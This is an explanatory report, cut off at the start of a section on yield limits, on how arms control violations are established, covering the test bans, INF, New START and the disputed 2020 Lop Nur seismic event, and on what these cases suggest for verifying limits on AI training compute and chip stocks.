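# Clear and Contested Violations in Arms Control, and What They Suggest for Limits on AI Compute

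## Background: the agreements and how a breach is established

In arms control agreements, states accept limits on the weapons they may test, build or keep, usually because a rival accepts the same limits. Each side gives something up, so each wants to know whether the other is complying, and verification is the process of finding out. A state that finds a breach, or what looks like one, still has to convince others that it occurred.

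A violation is clear when outsiders can detect the act, identify it, attribute it and show that it breaches the agreement, using evidence that third parties can check. A large underground nuclear explosion, for example, is hard to dispute because seismometers on several continents detect it. A violation is deniable when the accused can keep offering an explanation that those third parties cannot rule out. Some breaches depend on a figure or capability that the accused can dispute for years, as Russia did over the range of its 9M729 cruise missile.

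Researchers and some AI executives have proposed international limits on the development of advanced AI, many of which would limit computing power. The distinction between clear and contested violations is relevant to these proposals because whether such limits could hold depends in part on whether anyone could show that a state had broken them.

### The test bans

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and it remains in force. Its negotiators had also wanted to ban underground explosions, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts why they did not. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspectors on the ground, who could also spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither figure came from a technical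 expert; each government was choosing how much doubt to accept. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and in the end they left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive inspection.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The agreement, called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, did not enter into force until 1990. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, attributes the delay to allegations of cheating and mutual distrust, during which each country carried out about 300 more underground tests. The limit still binds the United States and Russia, though it has mattered little since both stopped announcing nuclear explosions in the early 1990s.

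The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, of any size, anywhere. By SWP's count, 187 states have signed it and 178 have ratified it, but it is not in force because it requires ratification by 44 particular states with nuclear capabilities, and only 35 of those ratifications are in place. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Most states observe the ban anyway, and the treaty's organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Signatories also have a general duty under the law of treaties not to undermine a treaty's object and purpose. Still, a government that accuses China of a secret test is relying on a treaty that has never taken full legal effect, so China's legal obligation can be disputed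 even before anyone examines the seismic evidence.

### The missile and warhead treaties

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles, ballistic or cruise, with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy the ones they had within three years and could not own, build or flight-test any more.

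The treaty also combined the three main tools of verification, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history, *INF Treaty*, describes in detail. A declaration is a party's own statement of what it holds or does. Each side gave the other lists of its missiles, launchers and bases, and gave notice when something moved. In an inspection, officials from the other side visit to compare the declaration with what is there. INF inspectors visited bases at short notice, watched missiles being destroyed, and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other monitoring tools, which it uses without entering the other's territory. The treaty forbade each party to interfere with the other's monitoring tools or to hide things from them.

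The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, but the ban had no end date. So when the United States formally accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, inspectors had no right to check. Russia denied the accusation and made its own against the United States. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, and the treaty ended that day.

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (long-range warheads ready for use), 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers to carry them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. NTI's *The End of New START* describes the checks: data exchanges, short-notice inspections, and a Bilateral Consultative Commission that had to meet at least twice a year. A consultative commission is a standing body in which the parties raise compliance questions and try to settle them.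 Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The two governments halted inspections during the pandemic and never restarted them, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). A few days later, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the old ceilings as long as the United States did. The Kremlin's original offer covered one year and included no verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised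 a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration contained no new ceilings and no way to verify any, according to the Slovak blogger Nanias (2026) in *Šen-čen*.

### What a limit on AI compute would be

An AI model acquires its abilities in a training run, the computation that produces it or develops it further. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total is a simple product:

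total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

If 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A cap on training runs would set a maximum for this product in any single run. A limit on chip stocks would set a maximum for the first factor, the number of chips a state may hold. Because chips differ in speed, it would probably count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. A stock limit slows training without ruling out any particular run, since a tenth of the chips can reach the same total in ten times as long. A run cap rules out the largest runs but does not restrict how many chips a state holds.

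Daley examines one milder version, an agreement between the United States and China under which runs above a certain size stay legal as long as the state declares them in advance and lets the other side monitor them. This would give each side warning, and he thinks it is a weaker but more plausible bargain than a ceiling.

As of late November 2026, no binding international treaty capped training runs or limited chip stocks. The nearest thing was a September agreement between the United States and China to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries planned to discuss ways to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to share testing methods. In mid-November the warning mechanism was still not operating,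 and senior officials were contacting one another instead, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved in the decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. It would be hard to accuse either side of a breach, since they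 have published no common wording and have not settled which operations count as major.

The United States restricts the chips that China may buy, and on 16 November it took steps to tighten the rules on computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These are American export controls, so a Chinese company that gets around them may break American law, but China itself has made no commitment that it could breach.

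A treaty limit does not look close. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about the technical side. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judge that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install the equipment. They expect far more trouble with detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which is a concern because the one subject on which Trump and Xi are supposed to have agreed is closely related.

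### Five questions for an accuser

A speeding case contains all the parts of a treaty accusation, on a scale where they are easy to see.

1. Did something happen? A roadside radar records a speed of 71 at ten past two in the morning. Without the radar there is no case, however fast the car was going. This is detection.

2. What was it? The reading may come from a car, or from a stray reflection off a lorry in the next lane. Identification means ruling out the innocent causes of the same signal.

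3. Who did it? The number plate leads to the owner, who says that her brother was driving. Attribution ties the act to someone who answers for it.

4. Does it cross the legal line? If the limit is 50, a reading of 71 settles the matter, while a reading of 52 from a device accurate to within three settles nothing. There may also be a dispute about which limit applied on that stretch of road.

5. Can the evidence be shown to others? A police officer who judged the speed by eye may be entirely sure and entirely right. The court will want the calibrated record, and so will the driver's lawyer.

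An accusation can fail at any of these points, and strong evidence on one does not make up for weak evidence on another. A clear photograph of the driver is no help if the radar was faulty. In Daley's analysis, a secret cluster of chips is a problem of detection, whereas a run that a developer spreads across several firms or countries is a problem of accounting and attribution. Monitors may see every piece of such a run and still be unable to tell that the pieces belong together, or whose run it is.

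States also lack a court to rule on an alleged breach. The consultative commissions of the INF Treaty and New START consisted of the parties themselves, so the accused government took part as an equal and nobody present could overrule it. It could therefore easily reopen a question that the accuser thought was settled, such as whether the evidence was reliable, even after the discussion had moved on to consequences.

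Accusers also risk a false alarm, which is a finding of violation against a party that complied. Police forces commonly ignore speed readings just above the limit because their instruments are imperfect, and they accept that some speeders will go free. Treaty parties face the same tradeoff, since waiting for overwhelming evidence lets some cheating pass, while acting on weak evidence means sometimes accusing the innocent. A false accusation could wreck an agreement that was working.

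### Four kinds of rule

Which of the five questions gives most trouble depends on what the rule is about.

| Kind of rule | Weapons example | Possible AI counterpart | Hardest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event ban: no act of this type | Any nuclear explosion (1996) | Any training of new models during a pause | What was it? |
| Threshold: a maximum for one act | Underground explosions above 150 kilotons (1974) | Training runs above an agreed number of FLOP | Does it cross the legal line? |
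| Capability limit: what a system could do | Ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km (1987) | Chips able to train new models | Does it cross the legal line? |
| Stock limit: how many a party may hold | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (2010) | A ceiling on AI chips, in H100-equivalents | Did something happen, that is, does anything undeclared exist? |

An event ban sets a simple legal line because it prohibits any amount, but it can be hard to establish what the event was. A suspicious tremor under a test site might be a conventional explosion, a subcritical experiment (one that uses nuclear material but produces no self-sustaining chain reaction), or a nuclear explosion. As the United States reads the 1996 ban, only the last is a violation. The location usually settles who was responsible, because few people would believe that a foreigner had set off a bomb inside a guarded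 Chinese or Russian test site. Smaller explosions are harder to identify and eventually harder to detect, so violations of event bans are clear only when the event is big enough to detect and identify.

When an agreement sets a threshold, a country accused of a breach can admit to the activity and dispute only its size. The Soviet Union was allowed to explode nuclear devices underground after 1974, so there was often no dispute about whether or where it had done so. The dispute was about the size of the explosions, which outsiders had to estimate from a distance, with a margin of error. A compute cap would have the same weakness, and someone would also have to decide first which computations belong to a single run. An undeclared run could also escape notice altogether.

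Capability limits are also hard to verify because a state may never demonstrate the forbidden capability where others can observe it. A missile that has flown 450 kilometres in tests might be able to fly 600. The evidence is in its fuel tanks and engine, which the owner controls, so the accuser has to infer the range from satellites and other sources. The INF negotiators avoided this problem for existing missiles by listing them by name. According to NTI, the Soviet Union held that one of these, the SS-23, had never flown as far as 500 kilometres in a test, and it was listed only because the United States insisted. Once it was listed, its true range no longer mattered. But the list could not include a missile designed twenty years later.

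In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a similar rule for AI chips. Manufacturers would stop producing chips that can train new models and make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. An inspector would have to judge what a chip could do, regardless of how its owner had used it.

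To verify a stock limit, the verifier must count what a party has declared and also gain some confidence that nothing undeclared exists elsewhere. The second task is harder, and the other rules require much less of it. No number of visits to declared sites can prove that a party has nothing hidden. Finding one hidden depot large enough to put the party over the limit would establish a breach at once, but a search that finds nothing is strong evidence of compliance only if it would probably have found a depot had there been one. In New START's last years, the State Department detected no Russian breakout from the limits. But NTI reports that the department declared three years running that without inspections it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit, which stopped well short of accusing Russia of exceeding it.

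Real treaties mix these kinds of rules. The INF Treaty set a stock limit of zero and banned flight tests, which are events, but it defined the forbidden missile by a capability. An observer could therefore watch a launch and know who had carried it out without knowing whether it was illegal.

### Private certainty and public proof

The fifth question differs from the other four because it concerns public proof, which means evidence that others can examine and find convincing. A government can answer the other four to its own satisfaction and stop there, with only the private certainty that comes from convincing itself.

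In February 2026, American officials told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that an event in China on 22 June 2020 was a secret nuclear test, citing data from an international monitoring station. China rejected the charge outright. SWP takes it seriously and finds that Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation, but concludes that the evidence remains inconclusive and that nobody has independently confirmed the American estimate of the explosion's size. The United States could help clarify what happened by releasing more of its evidence, though SWP recognizes that it might not because doing so could expose how it collects intelligence.

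An accused state also has secrets to protect, even when it is innocent. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because giving a rival enough access to reassure it also shows it where to strike. A state that complied with a compute cap might refuse to open its data centres for this reason, since commercial laboratories and intelligence agencies may use the same machines. Refusing access is therefore weak evidence of a violation, though rivals will tend to treat it as strong evidence.

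An accusation of breach can win over other governments without being generally accepted. NATO's foreign ministers formally declared Russia in "material breach" of the INF Treaty in December 2018, more than four years after the United States made its accusation public. Russia still denied the accusation.

Politicians decide how much proof is enough. Instruments have known limits and error rates, which narrow the range of reasonable opinion but don't determine how much of the remaining doubt to tolerate. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, and adds that opponents of an agreement can treat every imaginable method of evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. A government also doesn't need to convince anyone else before it acts. The INF Treaty let each party decide for itself whether extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk and, if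 so, leave on six months' notice.

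## Nuclear explosions: what seismic evidence can and cannot settle

Seismologists take several steps to establish that a tremor was a nuclear explosion, and each step needs a signal strong enough to measure. As explosions get smaller, analysts lose the ability to tell them from earthquakes well before they lose the ability to detect them.

### From a tremor to a finding

A buried explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. The push spreads as a compressional wave, which squeezes and stretches the rock along the line of travel, as sound does to air. Seismologists call this the P wave, for "primary", because it arrives first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. The sliding also produces P waves, but it puts far more of its energy into shear waves, or S waves, which shake the rock from side to side and travel at little more than half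 the speed of P waves.

The test-ban treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, detects these waves with a simple program that compares the average ground motion over a short window with the average over a long one, and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a preset level. The seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) points out in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that this method works for any kind of signal but ignores the signal's shape. Some stations are arrays, groups of sensors whose recordings analysts add together so that random noise partly cancels. An array of N sensors can detect signals about √N times weaker than a single sensor can, so sixteen sensors give a fourfold gain in theory and somewhat less in practice.

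To find out how far away the source is, analysts can use the delay between the P and S waves. If P waves travel at 6 kilometres a second and S waves at 3.5, which are typical speeds in the upper crust, then:

distance in kilometres = delay in seconds × (6 × 3.5) / (6 − 3.5) = delay × 8.4

A delay of 50 seconds puts the source 420 kilometres away, somewhere on a circle around the station. The circles from three stations cross at one place. A single array can also estimate the direction of the source from the order in which the wave reaches its sensors, but the same error in direction shifts the estimated location further at longer range. At 720 kilometres, an error of five degrees shifts it about 60 kilometres.

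Depth alone can rule out a nuclear explosion. Nobody has drilled much deeper than 12 kilometres, so a source 30 kilometres down is an earthquake. Analysts estimate depth from the delay of an echo, a P wave that travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and follows the direct wave to the station. If the source is shallow, the echo follows so closely that the two waves overlap, and the depth may remain uncertain by several kilometres.

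For shallow events, analysts compare the strength of the P and S waves. A high P/S ratio suggests an explosion, because an outward push generates little shear. The comparison works best with stations on several sides, because earthquakes radiate unevenly and a station in some directions may record strong P waves and weak S waves from one.

Another test compares two measures of a seismic event's size. Body-wave magnitude is based on P waves that have passed through the Earth's interior, and surface-wave magnitude on slower waves that travel along its surface. An explosion lasts a fraction of a second and starts from almost a single point. A fault slips for longer and over a larger area, which generates stronger surface waves. When an explosion and an earthquake have the same body-wave magnitude, the explosion's surface-wave magnitude is typically about one unit lower, which means its surface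 waves are about a tenth the size. However, small explosions often produce surface waves too weak to measure.

Even a perfect seismic record would not show that an explosion was nuclear. A thousand tons of conventional explosive, set off all at once, would shake the ground much as a one-kiloton bomb does. The proof comes from radioactive gases, especially xenon. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces several radioactive forms of xenon, and because the gas hardly reacts with anything, some of it can seep up through cracks in the rock. Analysts run weather models to see whether the wind could have carried the xenon from the suspected site. They also compare the proportions of its different forms to tell a test from reactors and medical-isotope factories, which release xenon too. The most useful form, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so air samples have to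 be collected within weeks. A well-sealed test may release almost no xenon, so finding none is only weak evidence that an explosion was not nuclear.

### North Korea's tests

All the steps worked for North Korea's sixth test, in September 2017. The US Geological Survey registered it at magnitude 6.3 (Phelan 2026, *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*). In the following days, South Korea's nuclear safety commission found traces of xenon-133. The South Korean government estimated the yield at about 50 kilotons, while the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR estimated about 250. Despite this fivefold difference, no one doubted that the explosion was nuclear or that North Korea was responsible.

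The first test, in October 2006, was far smaller. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) gives a magnitude of 4.08, estimated by the treaty organisation's data centre. That is just over two units below the 2017 figure, so the ground motion was more than a hundred times weaker. American intelligence put the yield below one kiloton and announced that air samples collected two days after the test contained radioactive debris. About two weeks later, a treaty monitoring station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, which weather models traced back to North Korea.

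Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, measured how well the P/S ratio works at this site by comparing all six tests with six aftershocks that followed the last two. Using one array in South Korea, they calculated a probability above 99.996 per cent that any given aftershock did not belong with the explosions. Conditions were nearly ideal because all twelve events came from almost the same place and their waves crossed the same rock to reach the stations. Any difference between the recordings therefore had to come from the source.

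North Korea also announced every test. Monitors reported no radioactive gas they could link to the second test, in 2009, but hardly anyone doubted that it was nuclear, partly because the government had said it was. These tests show what the instruments can do, but not how a dispute would go if the country responsible denied having tested.

Even here, small events are hard to interpret. The data centre found more than 20 weak events near the test site between January and October 2021, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences*. Almost all events in that zone are below magnitude 3, and only two of the treaty's seismic stations can detect them, sometimes barely above the background noise. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) examines whether similar events after the 2013 and 2016 tests were aftershocks or hidden nuclear tests.

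### Below 500 tons

*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) puts the capability of the treaty organisation's network at about 500 tons of TNT and above, which is roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. The network also picks up much smaller disturbances, but Floyd (2026) told diplomats in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* that the organisation cannot determine the origin of everything its sensors register.

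The figure is also worldwide, and performance varies from place to place. Kitov estimates that around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang, the data centre's reviewed catalogue is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. Below that, the centre's standard methods miss many real events. Analysts can detect smaller events where they have recordings of earlier ones to use as templates. They slide the old recording along the new data and look for a stretch with the same shape, which can reveal a signal that is hard to see by eye. Kitov says this lowers the detection threshold by a factor of ten, provided the new event is close to the old one.

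Former test sites are well suited to this method because seismologists have recordings of the tests. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They thought templates might let the network detect an underground explosion of a few tons or less at such a site. A country that wanted to hide a small test might therefore do better to test somewhere new, although the construction of a new site would be visible in satellite images.

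A state could also weaken the signal at its source by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and cracks its surroundings. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it presses on the walls, and the pressure may be too low to break them. The walls then flex and spring back, sending out much weaker waves. The United States tried this in 1966 with the Sterling test in a Mississippi salt dome, and the Soviet Union did its own experiments.

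Liang takes the main estimates of the effect from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences. The largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in salt. In hard rock the report expected a factor of 20 to 40. A tunnel is a less effective shape than a sphere, and Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities that reduced the signal by a factor of 5 to 10. Multiplying by these factors gives the true yield behind a signal of a given strength:

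| Setting | Reduction | True yield if it looks like 10 tons | True yield if it looks like 500 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | none | 10 tons | 500 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tons | 2.5 to 5 kilotons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons | 10 to 20 kilotons |
| Large cavity in salt | up to 70 | up to 700 tons | up to 35 kilotons |

The last column is mostly theoretical. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which requires excavating some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. The volume grows roughly in proportion to the yield, so 20 kilotons would require excavating and disposing of around 670,000 cubic metres. Radioactive gas may also reach the surface through cracks in hard rock, and Kitov expects the leak to reveal the test even if no seismometer detects it. Thick salt keeps the gas in,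 but a country can use it only where it has the deposits.

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test. Analysts can use recordings of a known explosion to check how much a cavity weakens the seismic signal.

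### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

The seismic signal from the event that American officials call a secret Chinese test, taken at face value, corresponds to a yield far below 500 tons. In a compliance report of August 2019, the State Department expressed concern about Chinese testing activities. The United States said then that China had probably carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments in 2018, but it did not say that China had broken the test ban. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made that accusation on 6 February 2026, when he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, that it had used decoupling to hide them, and that it was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations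 as a signatory.

Floyd said the same day that the monitoring network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed that finding. On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. Donald Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

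On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details of the American case at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event there, and that there was very little chance it was anything but "a singular explosion" (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He would not say how large he thought the explosion was. He also declined to tell the American broadcaster NPR whether the government had intelligence besides the seismic readings (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

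On the same day, Floyd (2026) issued a second statement saying that the network had in fact detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Greenwich time. Both were far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, and he said that these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

Floyd's two statements are compatible. Floyd first said that nothing on that date looked like a nuclear test, and eleven days later gave coordinates for two events that were too small to identify. Shigeru Osugi, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, found it unclear why the second statement differed from the first. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, also notes that the treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to its member states. Floyd's staff can describe what the instruments recorded, but they have no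 authority to rule that a state has violated the treaty.

NORSAR analyzed the event separately and published its view on 19 February. It found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the alleged time. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, a pattern an explosion can produce, but NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce it too, especially in observations from a single good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

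The signal's weakness explains much of this caution. Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026). In February 2022, an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred near the site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) could compare recordings of it from stations across central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that it resembled the earthquakes more. The 2022 event's waves were roughly a hundred times larger than those of a magnitude 2.75 event.

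SWP places the epicentre beneath the test site and says that national monitoring stations also recorded the event. Osugi notes that Floyd's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the site, and reports NORSAR's view that only the station in Kazakhstan detected the events. NORSAR also said that nobody could fix the location precisely. Floyd's two sets of coordinates are about 59 kilometres apart. If both are accurate, the two signals came from different places, but at this distance from the station, an error of five degrees in direction could account for the whole gap. The published data therefore do not establish whether the event happened at the test site.

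SWP argues that the double signal matches neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining explosion. It interprets the first signal as a decoupled explosion and the second as the cavity collapsing. This is possible because underground explosions do cause collapses. Seismologists attribute a smaller event eight and a half minutes after North Korea's 2017 test to a collapse. But Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that two closely spaced jolts can also be earthquakes. A collapse is also a little hard to reconcile with very effective decoupling, which depends on the cavity walls surviving the blast more or less intact. And if the signals came from places 59 kilometres apart, the second can't be the cavity from the first explosion collapsing.

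The State Department estimates the explosion's yield at 10 tons, according to SWP. NORSAR's estimate is 3 to 15 tonnes, as Osugi reports it, while Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's verification work, told NPR that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons. These figures assume no decoupling. With decoupling, Dando thought the yield could have reached hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. SWP calculates 200 to 400 tons with decoupling and argues that a yield of this size points to a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions used in permitted weapons experiments are smaller.

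This argument is close to circular. The higher yield follows only if China decoupled the explosion, and China would have had little reason to do that unless it was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the shaking, an independent analyst, Christopher Wright, told *Science*. Analysts also disagree about the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the site as a salt lake well suited to decoupling, but Liang reports that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock. The geology affects how much a cavity could muffle an explosion and how well it would hold the gas.

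Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They caution that the site is large and that a test need not leave visible traces. American officials have not announced detecting any radioactive gas. Only air samples collected at the time could help now, because any xenon released would have decayed years ago. *Science* lists other evidence that could settle the matter, such as intercepted conversations or pictures of a containment vessel before its installation, but American officials have not said whether they have any.

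Seismologists have published little about that day since the accusation, but Kitov searched the monitoring network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 using templates from 76 earlier events. His search covered 38 to 45 degrees north and 84 to 93 degrees east and found 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, mostly at places with a history of activity, which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mines and other industry.

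His results do not decide the case either way. News reports had given him only the date, so he searched three whole days and did not specifically examine the 09:18 signals. His templates also came from the data centre's catalogue, whose events for this region he describes from 2003 onwards. China's last announced test was in 1996, so the templates apparently did not include a nuclear explosion. A computer found the 30 candidates automatically, and an analyst would still have to review them.

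The reviewed catalogue does list one event from that day, at 10:38 Greenwich time with a magnitude of 3.87. It is almost certainly the earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez found in American records at 6:38 p.m. Chinese time and ruled out because it was about 200 kilometres from the test site. Its depth is 10 kilometres in the American records, but the treaty organisation's catalogue places it at the surface. Since the two agencies differ this much on an event more than ten times stronger than the one at 09:18, depth is unlikely to settle what the smaller event was.

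China probably has better data. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that readings from more stations could settle the question and that Chinese seismologists surely have them, because the China Earthquake Administration runs a large network. Releasing those readings would be the simplest way to show that the event was an earthquake, so Beijing's failure to do so counts somewhat against China. But outsiders have little access to that network even in ordinary times, so this failure is weaker evidence than it might seem. The treaty's provisions for consultations and on-site inspections will apply only if it enters into force.

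### How one record supports opposite verdicts

Yeaw and Dando both looked at seismic data and reached different conclusions. They may disagree about the signal itself, but even people who agree on how strong the evidence is could reach opposite verdicts.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a record like this one is ten times likelier if a nuclear explosion took place than if the cause was innocent. Bayes' rule gives the effect on a person's beliefs:

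odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × 10

An analyst who thought beforehand that there was a 1 per cent chance of a secret test that day starts with odds of 1 to 99. The evidence raises the odds tenfold, to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. Another analyst, who put the chance at 30 per cent, starts at 30 to 70 and ends at 300 to 70, or about 81 per cent. The first would call the charge unproven and the second would call it very likely, even though both read the seismogram correctly.

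More evidence could lead the two analysts to agree, but it would have to be very strong. To be 95 per cent confident that the event was an explosion, the suspicious analyst needs evidence about 44 times as likely under an explosion as under an innocent cause, and the sceptical one needs evidence about 1,900 times as likely. Xenon in the right proportions, carried by the right winds, might be strong enough to convince both, but a P/S ratio from one distant station is not.

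There are reasons for both starting points. China has conducted only 45 announced nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, so its weapons designers would learn a lot from each new test. Satellite images also show new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told NPR that the activity at the site fits the American claims and that secret intelligence may support them. If American officials chose this date because of an intercepted message, their starting probability could reasonably be much higher than anyone else's, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

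Seismic monitoring can also raise false alarms, because small tremors are common and nearly all of them have nothing to do with nuclear tests. Kitov's search found about ten candidates a day in one region. If a method for identifying explosions wrongly flagged one in twenty of them, it would raise a false alarm every two days. In 1997, the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Social media users claimed that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests, but Floyd has rejected that claim, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

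If a nuclear explosion took place beneath Lop Nur, it was China's, but accusers usually also have to establish who was responsible. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite built to detect nuclear tests recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce such flashes, and a test there by any member of the 1963 treaty would have breached it. A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not nuclear and might have come from a tiny meteoroid striking the satellite. Others in the American government thought it was a bomb. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, separately or together, but neither has admitted to a test, and governments have never formally agreed on what the flash was or who caused it.

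## Numerical limits: explosive yield and weapon counts

For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit set in 1974, even though an explosion that size raises none of the doubts that surround the tremor at Lop Nur. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the dispute.

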